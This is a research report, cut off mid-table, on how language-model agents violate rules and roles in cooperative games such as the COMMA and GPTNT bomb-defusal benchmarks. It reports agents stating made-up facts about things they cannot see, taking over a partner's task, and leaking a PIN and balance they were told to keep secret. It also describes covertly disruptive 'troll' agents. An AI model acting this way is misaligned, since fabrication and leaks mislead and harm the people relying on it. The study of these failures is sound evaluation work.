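# How language model agents break rules and roles in cooperative games with partial information

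## Roles, rules and hidden information: what counts as a violation

A cooperative game is one whose players win or lose together. Many are also games of *partial information*, in which no player can see everything that matters to the team's task. In Taboo, one player knows a word and must get a partner to guess it without using the word itself or a few related ones. In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see every hand but their own. In the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, one player looks at a bomb and another reads the manual for defusing it. These games also have *information asymmetry*, which means that different players hold different pieces of the needed information and have to talk to put them together. Besides moves, the rules of such a game cover who may see what, who may say what, and who does each part of the task.

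Since about 2023, researchers have been testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on games like these. The models sometimes make mistakes that would seem very odd in a person. For example, a model may describe a puzzle it cannot see. In other cases, the model that can see the puzzle asks its partner what is in it, and the partner answers even though it cannot see the puzzle. These lapses take some care to distinguish from ordinary bad play, because a lost game looks much the same either way.

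### How a language model plays

A language model has to receive the rules of a game and play it through text. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, illustrate this with a round of Taboo between two copies of Llama-3.1-405B. A program called the Game Master sends one copy, the describer, a prompt that explains the game, gives the target word ("ugly"), lists three forbidden words and asks for a reply beginning with "CLUE:". The describer gives a clue about something not pleasing to the eye. The Game Master inserts the clue into a different prompt, which explains the guesser's role, and sends it to the other copy. That copy guesses "eyesore", and the Game Master sends the guess to the describer with a request for another clue.

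Most of the experiments have the same four parts. The *role prompt* explains the game and the player's role in it. The private observation is the target word in this game and a screenshot or a manual in others. The two models communicate only through a message channel. The *game program* is the software that runs the game and may check whether moves are legal. Each model receives its role description and its partner's messages in one long text, and little else keeps it in its role.

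*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on the bomb game, models this arrangement as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The game has a state (the bomb, its timer and the messages in transit), and each player has its own set of possible actions and its own partial view of that state. All players share a single reward, which is 1 if they defuse the bomb and 0 otherwise. At each turn, the *expert*, who holds the instructions but cannot see or touch the puzzle, receives the manual and any new messages. The *solver* (called the Defuser in GPTNT), who sees the puzzle and acts on it but lacks the instructions, receives recent screenshots and any new messages.

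Researchers also have to decide which models play together. In *self-play*, copies of one model fill all the roles. In *cross-play*, which Parekh and colleagues call other-play, different models fill them. Copies in self-play do not share a memory, and each knows only its own side of the game. But because they share habits and blind spots, they may be poor judges of each other's errors.

### Kinds of violation

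A *rule violation* is a move or message that the stated rules of the game forbid. A *role violation* is an action outside the player's assigned role, such as doing the partner's job or claiming to see what the partner sees. The two often overlap because the rules usually describe the roles.

The simplest violation is an *illegal move*. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), two players sit at opposite sides of a table, and neither may move an object beyond their reach. A player makes a *forbidden disclosure* by saying something the rules require them to withhold. The describer in Taboo does this by saying the target word. So does a solver who gives away the PIN in the cash-machine puzzle from *COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of ten puzzles for a solver and an expert.

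In a *role reversal*, an agent speaks or acts as if it were its partner. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studies this in negotiations, where the two sides want different things, but the failure carries over to cooperative games. In the paper's example, a model booking a hotel room for a customer starts talking like the hotel and proposes a package. The model playing the hotel accepts without correcting it.

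A player is *taking over a partner's task* when it keeps its own identity but does the other's work. For example, a solver guesses the instructions and presses a button without consulting the expert. Ossowski and colleagues count this as "miscommunication", together with any failure to follow the partner's instructions, and use a separate category, "roleplay", for a player that mistakes itself for its partner. They classify errors by what went wrong in the conversation, which is not quite the same as classifying them by the rule a player broke.

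The remaining two categories are the *unanswerable request*, a question whose answer the partner cannot work out from anything it has seen or been told, and the *fabricated answer*, a reply that states as fact something the speaker had no means of knowing. They often occur together, but a partner who gets an unanswerable request can always reply that it does not know. An answer counts as fabricated even if it happens to be true, as when an expert correctly guesses a wire's colour and states it as fact.

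### When a partner cannot answer

This report uses its own working definition of what a player "cannot work out". A request to a player is unanswerable if two game states fit everything the player has seen and been told but would give different answers.

In symbols, let $h$ be everything the player has seen and been told, let $S(h)$ be the set of game states that fit $h$, and let $q(s)$ be the true answer to the question in state $s$. The player can answer the question exactly when

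$$q(s) = q(s') \quad \text{for all } s, s' \in S(h).$$

A player has enough information to answer a request if the answer is the same in every game state consistent with what the player knows. The game state has to include the text of the instructions as well as the puzzle, because a solver who has never seen the manual cannot tell one possible manual from another. The standard is logical rather than practical, so a request is still answerable if the player holds two clues that together imply the answer but fails to combine them.

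A request the partner cannot answer is a violation only if the asker was told, or could infer, that the partner lacks access to the fact. Otherwise it is a reasonable attempt. In the table-top game of Peng and colleagues, two players sort objects into bins. The clues that determine where each object belongs are split between them, and neither player knows which clues the other has. A player who asks about the toy bear may find that the partner has no clue about it, and the question will have used up a move, but asking was the only sensible way to find out. If the partner replies that it knows nothing about the bear and the player asks again before either has learned anything new, the second request is a violation.

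### Four wires

One of the COMMA puzzles shows the solver between three and six coloured wires and a serial number. The solver must cut the right wire. Only the expert has the rules, which for four wires, counted from the top, amount to this:

1. If there are at least two red wires and the serial number ends in an odd digit, cut the last red one.
2. If not, but the last wire is yellow and none is red, cut the first wire.
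3. If not, but exactly one wire is blue, cut the first wire.
4. If not, but at least two wires are yellow, cut the last wire.
5. In all other cases, cut the second wire.

Suppose the wires are red, blue, red and yellow, and the serial number ends in 2. There are two red wires, but the serial number is even, so rule 1 does not apply. The last wire is yellow, but there are red wires, so rule 2 does not apply either. Exactly one wire is blue, so rule 3 applies and the correct cut is the first wire.

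In this made-up exchange, which uses COMMA's rules, the solver correctly reports the first, second and fourth wires and the serial number, then asks the expert what colour the third wire is. The expert replies that it is blue. Working from red, blue, blue and yellow, the expert finds only one red wire, which rules out rule 1. Rule 2 fails as before. Rule 3 fails because there are now two blue wires, and rule 4 fails because there is only one yellow wire. The expert therefore applies rule 5 and tells the solver to cut the second wire. The solver cuts it, and the game program records a mistake.

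The solver's question fails the test because a bomb with a red third wire and a bomb with a blue one both fit everything the expert has heard but require different answers. The question is also a violation, since Ossowski and colleagues remind the solver in its prompt that "the expert cannot see the image". The expert's reply is a fabricated answer. The expert's own prompt includes an instruction to ask for clarification if the solver has not provided enough information, so the expert should have asked the solver for the colour.

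The same reasoning sorts out what else the two may ask each other.

| Question | Who asks | Can the partner answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What colours are the wires, from top to bottom? | Expert | Yes, the solver sees them |
| Is the last digit of the serial number odd? | Expert | Yes, the solver sees it |
| Which details do you need from me? | Solver | Yes, the expert has the rules |
| Which wire do I cut? (after a full description) | Solver | Yes |
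| Which wire do I cut? (before any description) | Solver | Not yet |
| What colour is the third wire? | Solver | No, the expert cannot see it |
| Which rule applies to four wires? | Expert | No, the solver has no manual |

A question that the expert can't answer yet is slightly awkward to classify. Strictly, a solver that opens the game by asking which wire to cut has made an unanswerable request, because different bombs require different cuts. But the solver has the missing facts and can supply them in its next message, so the question is premature but fairly harmless. The expert also doesn't always need a full description of the bomb to reply. If it knows only that there are four wires, exactly one of them red and exactly one blue, rule 3 applies regardless of the wire order and serial number, and the answer is to cut the first wire.

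### Mistakes, violations and cheating

In a variant of the example, the solver never asks about the third wire. It looks at the picture, misreads red as blue, and reports red, blue, blue, yellow. The expert applies the rules correctly and says to cut the second wire. This leads to the same wrong cut and the same recorded mistake, but nobody has broken a rule, because the solver did its job by describing what it thought it saw. Ossowski and colleagues put such failures in a separate category, "misinterpretation". The two cases differ in whether the speaker had access to what it described, not in whether the description was true.

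An agent cheats when it breaks a rule knowingly and for some purpose, but a transcript of a violation seldom shows what the agent knew or why it acted. Researchers can supply the purpose themselves. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) tests teams of four agents in a shared kitchen. Every agent gets the same cooperative instructions, but the "troll" agents also get a hidden persona that overrides those instructions, so researchers know the cause when a troll disrupts the team. If a model with purely cooperative instructions claims to see a wire it cannot see, confusion is usually a simpler explanation than cheating, and "violation" should not imply bad intent.

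### Rules in the software and rules in the prompt

The program makes some rules impossible to break. In GPTNT, the expert's software has no connection to the game, so no picture of the bomb can reach the expert. The expert can only send messages or wait, so it cannot cut a wire, even if it claims to have done so.

Other rules exist only as instructions in a prompt. Parekh and colleagues tell the expert never to read the manual out verbatim, and tell both players to ignore anything they already know about the game. The program delivers every message as written, even if it quotes the manual, and cannot stop a model from remembering a manual that has been on the internet for years. Ossowski and colleagues rewrote most of their manuals partly for this reason. One puzzle in COMMA has both kinds of rule. The program compares the solver's chosen action with the list of valid ones, letter by letter,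 but the ban on revealing the PIN is only an instruction. A solver that reveals it can still finish the puzzle and get full marks.

Where the program enforces a rule, researchers can count only attempts to break it, and a low count of illegal moves may reflect the software more than the player. What happens after an attempt differs from game to game. In *Clembench* (2023), an early collection of such games, the Game Master asks again after an invalid move and abandons the game if no valid one arrives. The share of abandoned games measures rule-following separately from skill. *clembench-2024* (2024) keeps that separation and does not count a game as played to the end if a reply is in the wrong format. GPTNT skips the player's turn when it can find no usable action in the reply. In one of their conditions, Peng and colleagues have the model propose four actions at a time and let a rule checker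 pick the first valid one, so the finished game contains fewer illegal moves than the model proposed.

### Who might notice

The game program, the partner, a model judge or a human reader could catch a violation. Noticing that something went wrong is different from *attribution*, which means naming the player responsible.

The game program is quick and consistent, but it checks only the rules coded into it. In the four-wire example, it would record the solver's wrong cut but not the colour the expert invented. Anyone who read only its log would blame the solver alone, even though the expert was at least partly at fault.

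The partner is the only one of the four who can correct a mistake through conversation during the game. The solver in the example can see the third wire and could have objected as soon as the expert called it blue. Models are not very good at catching such mistakes. Parekh and colleagues gave five models from 2025 and early 2026 multiple-choice questions about single moments of the bomb game. As experts, the models recognised descriptions that clashed with the manual 49.7% of the time on average. As solvers, they did better at spotting references to things that were not in the picture (68.4%), but when a question could have referred to more than one thing, they noticed the ambiguity only 7.3% of the time.

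A *model judge* is a language model that reads transcripts and labels the errors in them. Shekkizhar and colleagues also use theirs to identify whether an agent slipped out of its role, which agent it was, and in which message it first happened. Their judge's labels matched those of human readers 91.1% of the time on 150 conversations. Ossowski and colleagues report 94% agreement for theirs, but on about 50 conversations that they had also used to refine the judge's instructions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The errors a judge can find depend on the information it is given. It can catch the invented colour from the transcript and the role descriptions alone, because an expert should not be reporting colours, but to catch the misread wire it needs the picture or a record of the true state of the game.

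Human readers can supply the standard for the judges and recognise failures that nobody has named yet. The COMMA categories began with researchers looking through failed conversations. But reading is slow, and the COMMA puzzle set produces 1,000 conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues checked 150 of more than 2,500 conversations by hand.

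## Puzzle solver and expert: the COMMA benchmark

COMMA, the source of the four-wire example, splits the bomb game into ten small puzzles that a solver and an expert work through by text. Ossowski and colleagues published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Parekh and colleagues point out that COMMA drops the original game's time pressure, three-dimensional bomb and need to deal with several puzzles at once, in order to isolate communication. Time pressure therefore can't explain a pair's failure, and the conversations are short enough to read.

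### What each player sees and remembers

At each turn the solver receives its role prompt, a screenshot of the puzzle, the program's response to its last action and the whole conversation so far. The expert has the manual and the conversation. The program reports a wrong button press only to the solver, so the expert learns of the mistake only if the solver mentions it.

This matters most in the memory puzzle, which has five stages. Many of its rules depend on earlier presses, such as a rule to press the button in the same position as in stage 1. The solver knows what it pressed and the expert knows the rule, so one of them has to tell the other before they can choose the next button. A wrong press sends them back to the first stage. In the "Who" puzzle, the expert has to ask the solver for information. If the display reads "YES", for example, the expert has to ask what is written on the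 middle-left button, according to the manual. The solver reads out the label, and the expert looks it up in a second list to find the button to push. This request is reasonable because the solver can see the label.

The other puzzles involve coloured grids, symbols on a keypad, a maze, a hidden password and arithmetic with letters. Two of them, a cash machine and an online medical consultation, also give the solver secrets to keep. Each puzzle has 100 fixed starting states, so a full run has 1,000 conversations. A conversation ends after ten turns or three mistakes.

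Both role prompts end with an instruction in capitals to write only one's own side of the dialogue, presumably because models otherwise tend to write their partner's lines too. The solver is also told to act only when it is certain of the solution, and otherwise to describe the picture and ask.

That condition makes it harder to say when a solver is breaking its role by playing alone. In the wire puzzle, a solver without the manual has no reason to be certain, so cutting a wire without asking breaks the instruction. But the password puzzle offers three letters for each of five positions, or 243 combinations, and the answer is a common English word such as "about" or "write". A solver that knows English could probably find the word by itself and be fairly sure of it. Ossowski and colleagues describe the puzzles as impossible to solve without talking to the expert, but that seems too strong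 for the password puzzle.

### The scores

Ossowski and colleagues measure success with a full score, which counts only finished puzzles, and a partial score, which also gives credit for progress through puzzles with several steps. In the table, each model plays both roles, while the human solver works with GPT-4o as the expert. The random player picks its actions at random.

| Solver | Partial success | Full success | Mistakes per puzzle |
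|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with a GPT-4o expert | 69.01% | 65.14% | 0.93 |
| o4-mini | 53.98% | 50.94% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o | 41.74% | 32.50% | 1.41 |
| Random play | 18.70% | 12.20% | 2.15 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 14.97% | 9.90% | 2.27 |

These results come from older models. The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024 and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from April 2025. LLaVA-CoT is a small open model trained to reason step by step. The project's repository lists no tested model newer than o4-mini. Newer models still failed the full bomb game when Parekh and colleagues tested them in 2026, but that game is much harder than COMMA, so the result doesn't show how those models would do on COMMA.

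The gap between o4-mini and GPT-4o is smaller than it appears from the published overall scores. GPT-4o played every puzzle 100 times. Ossowski and colleagues' standard errors imply that o4-mini also played the wire puzzle 100 times, but played each of the other nine only about 30 times. It solved 99% of its wire puzzles, its best result, so the extra games raise its overall score. Pooling all its games gives the published full success rate of 50.94%, but weighting the puzzles equally gives 39.8%. Its partial score falls from 53.98% to about 43.8%, only two points above GPT-4o's.

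The human score also needs careful interpretation. The human players were the researchers who designed the puzzles, and they knew the manuals, which an ordinary solver would not. They played roughly ten games of each puzzle. They describe their result as an upper bound on human performance in ideal conditions, but acknowledge that it may overstate or understate the gap between humans and models.

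Even so, the comparison is useful because it changes only the solver and keeps GPT-4o as the expert. Replacing the GPT-4o solver with a person raised full success from 4% to 80% in the maze and from 2% to 80% in the password puzzle, so the solver must have caused a large part of those failures. The change made almost no difference in the medical puzzle (61% with GPT-4o as solver, 60% with a person). Neither pair solved a single game of the colour-grid puzzle, which may be due to the expert or the ten-turn limit.

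A correct answer is also weak evidence that the players cooperated. Random play solved 57% of the wire puzzles. With four wires and three random guesses, the chance of picking the right wire at least once is $1 - (3/4)^3$, or about 58%, so a solver can ignore its expert and still win more than half the time.

### Four labels for what went wrong

To find out why pairs failed, Ossowski and colleagues sorted the errors into four types. Three appeared in the previous section: *misinterpretation* (misreading the puzzle), *roleplay* (mistaking oneself for the partner) and *miscommunication* (mainly ignoring the expert and playing alone). The fourth is the *repetition loop*, in which the solver repeats a wrong move in the same situation.

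Roleplay is the closest of the four to a role reversal. In one transcript, the expert behaves as if it could see the solver's screen. Anything it says about the screen beyond what the solver has reported is fabricated, and only the solver can object.

The labels fit the kinds of violation in the previous section only loosely:

| What happens | COMMA label | Kind of violation |
|---|---|---|
| The expert speaks as if it were the solver | Roleplay | Role reversal |
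| The solver acts without consulting the expert | Miscommunication | Taking over the partner's task |
| The solver hears correct advice and presses something else | Miscommunication | Failure to follow the expert |
| The solver misreads a colour | Misinterpretation | None |
| The solver repeats a wrong press | Repetition loop | None |
| The solver asks the expert what is on the screen | No label of its own | Unanswerable request |
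| The solver gives away its PIN | No label of its own | Forbidden disclosure |

The second row matters most for measuring how often models break their roles. A solver that plays alone has taken over the expert's job, yet it falls into the miscommunication category along with solvers that tried to follow the advice and made a mistake. The roleplay share therefore understates the number of role violations, and the totals don't show how much of the miscommunication share comes from role violations rather than ordinary errors.

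Unanswerable requests are even less visible in the count. A reader might label the exchange about the third wire in the four-wire example as roleplay, because the expert claims to see what the solver sees, or as miscommunication, because the conversation went wrong. Neither label shows that the solver asked a question its partner could not answer. If the expert had correctly replied that it couldn't see the wires, the bad question probably wouldn't have been counted at all.

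The labels have a similar gap on the expert's side. Three of the four describe the solver's behavior, and only roleplay can apply to the expert. No label covers an expert that reads the wrong line of the manual. If the expert gives the same bad advice twice and the solver follows it both times, the exchange counts as a repetition loop, which is defined as a solver's error. The labels can therefore show how a conversation failed, but they are a poor guide to which agent was responsible.

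The first version of the paper, from October 2024, breaks down the errors of two models. Miscommunication made up 44.5% of GPT-4o's errors, repetition 18.5% and misinterpretation 9.3%. For InternVL, a small open model, the shares were 30.0%, 40% and 12.0%. If each model's shares add up to 100%, roleplay can account for at most 27.7% of GPT-4o's errors and 18% of InternVL's. These figures come from a somewhat different set of puzzles, which included tests of quick reactions. A later chart on the project page covers all 1,000 puzzles and compares GPT-4o with LLaMA 3.2, another open model.

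Ossowski and colleagues concluded from the early figures that models fail at communicating more often than at seeing. That finding depends partly on the definitions, because miscommunication in that version also included cases where the solver described the puzzle wrongly to the expert. A solver may do this because it misread the picture, like the solver that mistook a red wire for a blue one. Moving such cases to misinterpretation would narrow the gap, though it's hard to say by how much. The definition on the project page no longer mentions wrong descriptions.

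Repetition is the least ambiguous of the four, because identifying it only requires matching a wrong action to an earlier one in the same state. The conversation history could help an agent avoid it. When Ossowski and colleagues removed that history, GPT-4o's partial score fell from 41.74% to 36.20%. Most of the loss came from the maze, where the score dropped from 33% to 3%. The history helped little on the other puzzles, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher without it on two of them.

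### How far to trust the judge

OpenAI's o1 was the model judge that labelled the conversations. Its 94% agreement comes from a set of ten representative examples of each error type and ten normal conversations. Ossowski and colleagues also gave the judge ground-truth conversations to work from, and they report no test on held-out conversations.

The judge's 94% accuracy on 50 conversations means it got 47 right and three wrong. Even if all 50 had been new to the judge, so small a sample would leave its true accuracy plausibly anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The average could also hide a weakness in one category. A judge that missed three of the ten roleplay examples and got everything else right would also score 94%.

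Another difficulty is that a judge can score very well on a balanced set of 50 conversations and still be unreliable on a rare error. One in five conversations in this set shows roleplay, and the researchers picked good examples of each type. Real failures are messier, and roleplay may be much rarer among them. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 conversations contain roleplay, and that the judge finds all 30 but also wrongly labels 3% of the rest as roleplay. That adds 29 false cases, so about half of the reported roleplay would not be roleplay.

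Ossowski and colleagues also worry that o1 may be biased when it labels conversations by models from its own family. They answer that the main results don't depend on o1's labels, because the program calculates success rates by fixed rules from the solver's actions. This is a good defence of the scores, but it doesn't cover the error shares, which are the results that bear on roles. The final conversations are in the project's repository, so anyone can label them again with better categories or another judge.

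Some of the solo play can be detected without a judge, from the program's records of average conversation length. On the wire puzzle, LLaVA-CoT averaged 0.55 turns and R1-OneVision, another small reasoning model, averaged 0.18. In most of R1-OneVision's games, the solver must have started cutting wires before exchanging a word with the expert. LLaVA-CoT solved 48% of these puzzles and R1-OneVision 45%, compared with 57% for random play, and both made slightly more mistakes than random play did. Ossowski and colleagues also interpret the short conversations as a sign that these solvers try actions on their own and ignore the expert.

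Solo play sometimes succeeded. On the medical puzzle, where the solver has to identify a skin condition from a picture and choose a treatment, o4-mini averaged only 0.8 turns and solved 57%, compared with 3% for random play. The manual for this puzzle comes from the Mayo Clinic's public guidelines, and o4-mini quite possibly learned enough medicine in training not to need it. It may even have been certain of its answers, and its prompt required only that. Anyone counting role violations would have to decide whether the solver did anything wrong, which the success rate doesn't show.

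### Keeping a PIN secret

The cash-machine puzzle tests whether the solver discloses forbidden information. The solver enters a PIN and checks its balance. According to the expert's manual, it should then withdraw $300 if the account holds at least $500, and deposit $100 otherwise. The solver must not reveal the PIN or the balance to the expert.

In most of COMMA, a good solver describes everything it sees and lets the expert decide. Here, that habit leaks private information. One example configuration in the repository has a PIN of 3285 and a balance of $600. A solver that reports the balance and asks what to do will get the correct answer but break the rule. The expert doesn't need to know the balance, so the safe approach is to ask it for all the conditions, compare them with the balance privately and withdraw the $300.

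The expert can make the leak more likely because it is instructed to ask for whatever is missing, and the balance is the obvious missing item here. A more careful expert might ask only whether the account holds at least $500. It would still learn something about the balance from a truthful yes, though not the amount. Whether that counts as a disclosure depends on how strictly one reads the instruction not to reveal the balance.

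GPT-4o solved 47% of these puzzles but often revealed the secrets in the process. Ossowski and colleagues write that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 "frequently fail to follow privacy-preserving instructions", although the prompt states them explicitly. The reasoning model o4-mini revealed secrets less often but solved only 17%. GPT-4o still ranks well above o4-mini by success rate because leaks don't lower the score.

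Human solvers finished every cash-machine puzzle without a mistake and kept the information private, while Gemini 2.0, which also leaked often, solved only 27%. These results don't support the idea that a model has to give up some secrecy to get the job done. Much of GPT-4o's failure seems to come from the difficulty of operating the machine. When Ossowski and colleagues gave a single copy of GPT-4o both the screen and the manual, so that it had nobody to inform and nothing to hide, it scored 8%. The puzzle involves moving through menus, sometimes back to an earlier one to switch from a deposit to a withdrawal, and a model can get lost there whether or not it reveals its PIN.

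The medical puzzle also has a secrecy rule, but it is vaguer. The solver must not reveal private health information, yet the expert can't diagnose a skin condition without hearing about it. The manual partly resolves this by listing names, addresses and social security numbers as examples of what to withhold. It also tells the expert to make sure the solver doesn't reveal them, but the expert can only react to a disclosure after reading it.

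Later work has taken up the harder version of the problem. In *MAGPIE*, a set of 200 tasks for groups of agents, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier privacy tests because a model could leave out the private facts without affecting the result. The same criticism applies to the cash machine once the solver thinks to ask for the rule, which makes the frequent leaks harder to excuse. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also studies how agents collaborate under privacy constraints. Outside games, Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) reports that agents can mishandle sensitive data in routine use, with no attacker involved. It also warns that automated and human evaluations of such cases can disagree, as they might over the expert's question about $500.

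### Do models expect a complete prompt?

Ossowski and colleagues suggest that models cooperate so badly because, in most training data, the prompt already contains everything needed for the answer. A question about a picture comes with the picture, and a mathematics problem states all its quantities. A model trained on millions of such examples would have had little practice in noticing that something is missing, and even less in asking someone else for it. In the first version of the paper, they named visual question answering and image captioning as typical sources of this kind of data.

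The idea fits the behavior of solvers that start cutting wires before asking anything. It could also explain why an expert answers a question about a picture it doesn't have, since such questions nearly always came with a picture in training. But Ossowski and colleagues didn't examine the training data of the models they tested or train a model on incomplete prompts to see whether it would behave better.

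The closest thing to such an experiment is a comparison they made for other reasons, between LLaMA 3.2 and LLaVA-CoT. LLaVA-CoT is a version of LLaMA 3.2 with further training on step-by-step reasoning about images. On the wire puzzle, the original model averaged 1.31 turns of conversation and the reasoning version 0.55. The average fell from 4.84 to 1.74 on the medical puzzle and from 4.03 to 2.33 on the memory puzzle. On these three puzzles, the model with more training on self-contained problems talked less, as the hypothesis predicts. But this is only one pair of models, and in the maze the conversations got longer, from 4.71 turns to 7.47. A conversation can also be short because the solver quickly used up its three mistakes.

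The test with a single copy of GPT-4o, however, suggests that split information is not the main obstacle. The model had both the picture and the manual in its prompt, which is exactly the situation its training is supposed to have prepared it for. It scored 40.41%, against 41.74% for two copies that had to talk, a difference well within the margin of error.

The average hides large differences between puzzles. In the arithmetic puzzle, letters are numbered from A as 0, and a red light means doubling a letter's number. D is 3, which doubles to 6, the number for G, so D is a correct button if the diagonally opposite button shows G. A single player can both see the letters and do the arithmetic, and GPT-4o's score rose from 32% to 66% when it played alone. On the wire puzzle, its score fell from 98% to 82%, even though the rules and the wires were now in the same prompt. Having to describe the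 wires to a partner may have made the model look at them more carefully.

GPT-4o did no better overall when it had all the information, so missing information can't be the main cause of its low score. The habit of expecting a complete prompt could still explain why some solvers ignore their experts. The small reasoning models did this most clearly, but the single-player test used GPT-4o, which usually did talk to its partner. Testing LLaVA-CoT the same way would be more informative. If it played well with the manual in its own prompt and badly with the manual in its partner's, this explanation would be much more convincing.

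## Defusing a bomb in real time: the GPTNT benchmark

In *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, released in 2015, two players have a few minutes to defuse a bomb by talking to each other. The bomb is a box with up to eleven small puzzles, called modules, on its front and back. Its narrow sides carry a serial number, batteries, ports and indicator lights, and the answer to a module may depend on them. The solver sees only one side of the bomb at a time and has to turn it to find these details. Each mistake earns a strike, which makes the timer run faster, and the third strike sets off the bomb.

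Ossowski and colleagues modelled COMMA on this game but let the players take turns, with no clock. GPTNT, which Parekh and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, runs the game itself.

### What the software blocks

Each player takes exactly one action per turn. The expert can only send a message or wait, while the solver can also turn the bomb, zoom in on a module, or click, hold and release a part of it. These limits prevent some role violations, but players can still send false messages.

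| What a player tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| The expert tries to cut a wire | The expert has no such action |
| The expert tries to look at the bomb | No picture of it ever reaches the expert |
| The solver tries to read the manual | The solver never receives it |
| The solver clicks on something that isn't on the screen | The program skips the turn |
| The solver cuts a wire without asking the expert | The program cuts the wire |
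| The solver reports a serial number it hasn't seen | The program delivers the message |
| The expert tells the solver to check the manual | The program delivers the message |

Only the prompts forbid the last three. Parekh and colleagues tell the solver to describe only what it observes directly. They tell the expert that the solver has no manual, and that the expert must ask again about any detail that matches nothing in the manual.

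The prompt also forbids the solver to mention location markers to the expert, who would mistake them for part of the bomb. These markers are coloured letters that the software draws over the picture so that the solver can say where to click. The program can count how often the solver tries to click on a marker that isn't there. InternVL 3.5 did this in 28.4% of its attempts to touch a module and Qwen3.5 in 11.4%, while the other three models almost never did. Parekh and colleagues give no such count for false reports or unanswerable requests, which someone would have to find by reading the messages.

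Companies that host models sometimes refuse to process a message because it triggers their content filters, though it isn't always clear why. The program then asks the sender, in the partner's name, to rephrase the message, and deletes the refused version from the partner's record. A request for clarification that appears to come from the partner may therefore have come from the program.

### Two clocks and five models

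In real-time play, the timer runs while the models write. If a model takes ten seconds to answer, the pair loses ten seconds, though the other player can keep acting while it waits. In the paused version, the timer stops while either model writes. Each solver turn takes about three seconds off the timer and expert turns take none, so a 75-second bomb allows 25 solver turns.

Parekh and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two smaller open models, Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters) and InternVL 3.5 (38 billion). They chose mid-sized models over the companies' largest ones and switched off extended reasoning, the long chain of thought many models produce before answering. In early trials, extended reasoning used more than 4,000 tokens per turn and took about a minute, while the main bombs last only three to five minutes. The models could still write a short line of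 reasoning before each action, within a limit of 1,000 tokens for both.

That choice makes sense in real time but less so when the clock is paused. Parekh and colleagues treat the paused scores as an upper limit on what a pair can do without time pressure. A pair with extended reasoning might well do better, so the scores are a limit only for models that think briefly. The newest of the five models dates from February 2026. The GPTNT project has a GitHub repository for further submissions, but the published results cover only these five and are little guide to how the largest models released since then would play.

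### How the models and people scored

The main test has ten bombs with three or four modules each, 34 modules in all. No model defused a bomb when copies of it played both roles in real time. The five models solved 15 modules in total, including five by Sonnet and one by InternVL.

Ten pairs of people defused 2.8 of the ten bombs and solved 20.8 modules on average. The best pair defused six bombs. The worst pair defused none but still solved 18 modules, more than all five models combined.

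The people had some advantages. They spoke instead of typing, played two tutorials first, and could discuss one bomb before starting the next. Eleven of the 20 had played the game before. But the models could consult the full manual and an exact record of the conversation at every turn. Parekh and colleagues present the human results as a reference point rather than a controlled comparison, though these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

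Pausing the clock helped only a little. Sonnet and GPT-5.2 each defused one of the ten bombs, and the other three models still defused none.

Parekh and colleagues then made the bombs easier by putting just one module on each. They used 110 of these bombs, ten for each of the eleven module types. Pairs of copies of the same model defused 9.5% on average with the clock running. They defused 24.4% when it was paused, compared with 2.7% for random play. Sonnet did best with 43 bombs (39.1%), one more than GPT-5.2. Sonnet defused all ten password bombs but none of the ten that required the solver to repeat a growing sequence of coloured flashes.

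Even with the clock paused, 57% of failures came from running out of time, which here means running out of turns. In those games, solvers spent about twice as much of their time turning and zooming as in other games, and experts increasingly just waited. Pairs that got a strike seldom recovered, and the next event was most often another strike.

### Changing the partner

Parekh and colleagues tested every combination of solver and expert on the same 110 bombs, with the clock paused. The table shows the percentage of bombs defused.

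| Expert | Sonnet as solver | GPT as solver | Gemini as solver | Qwen as solver | InternVL as solver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1 | 36.4 | 37.3 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.9 | 33.6 | 20.9 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7 | 38.2 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 20.7 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 19.1 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 23.6 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 15.5 |
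| Average | 31.5 | 30.7 | 20.5 | 12.7 | 8.9 | 20.9 |

The choice of solver matters more than the choice of expert. Averages range from 8.9% to 31.5% across solvers and from 15.5% to 28.0% across experts. This is unsurprising, since the solver has to read the bomb, describe it and then carry out the instructions.

A better expert can still help a lot when the solver describes the bomb reasonably well, but it can't replace information that the solver leaves out. Gemini as solver defused 23 bombs with a copy of itself as the expert and 41 with Sonnet. InternVL defused 14 with a copy of itself and only 12 with Sonnet.

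Parekh and colleagues also suggest that some pairs may work together better than their separate skills would predict, but the differences in their examples are too small to show much, and each pair tried each bomb only once. Sonnet's best result, with Gemini as its expert, was two bombs better than its result with a copy of itself. Gemini did six bombs better with InternVL as its expert than with GPT-5.2.

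In the table, models did slightly better when paired with a copy of themselves than with a different model, even though copies may share blind spots. The five self-play pairs average 24.4%, and the 20 cross-play pairs average about 20%. The comparison is balanced because every model fills each role equally often within each group.

### Spotting bad information

Parekh and colleagues used the multiple-choice questions described earlier to check whether one partner noticed the other's mistakes, which a final score doesn't show. There were 884 questions for the expert and 640 for the solver. Most tested ordinary skills such as reading and counting, but in four groups of questions the right answer was to object.

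As experts, the models had to recognise descriptions too vague to act on and descriptions that fit nothing in the manual, such as a wire in a colour that can't occur. As solvers, they had to recognise questions about things that weren't in the picture and questions that could refer to more than one thing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Expert: impossible description (70 questions) | Expert: vague description (64) | Solver: absent element (131) | Solver: ambiguous question (91) |
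|---|---|---|---|---|
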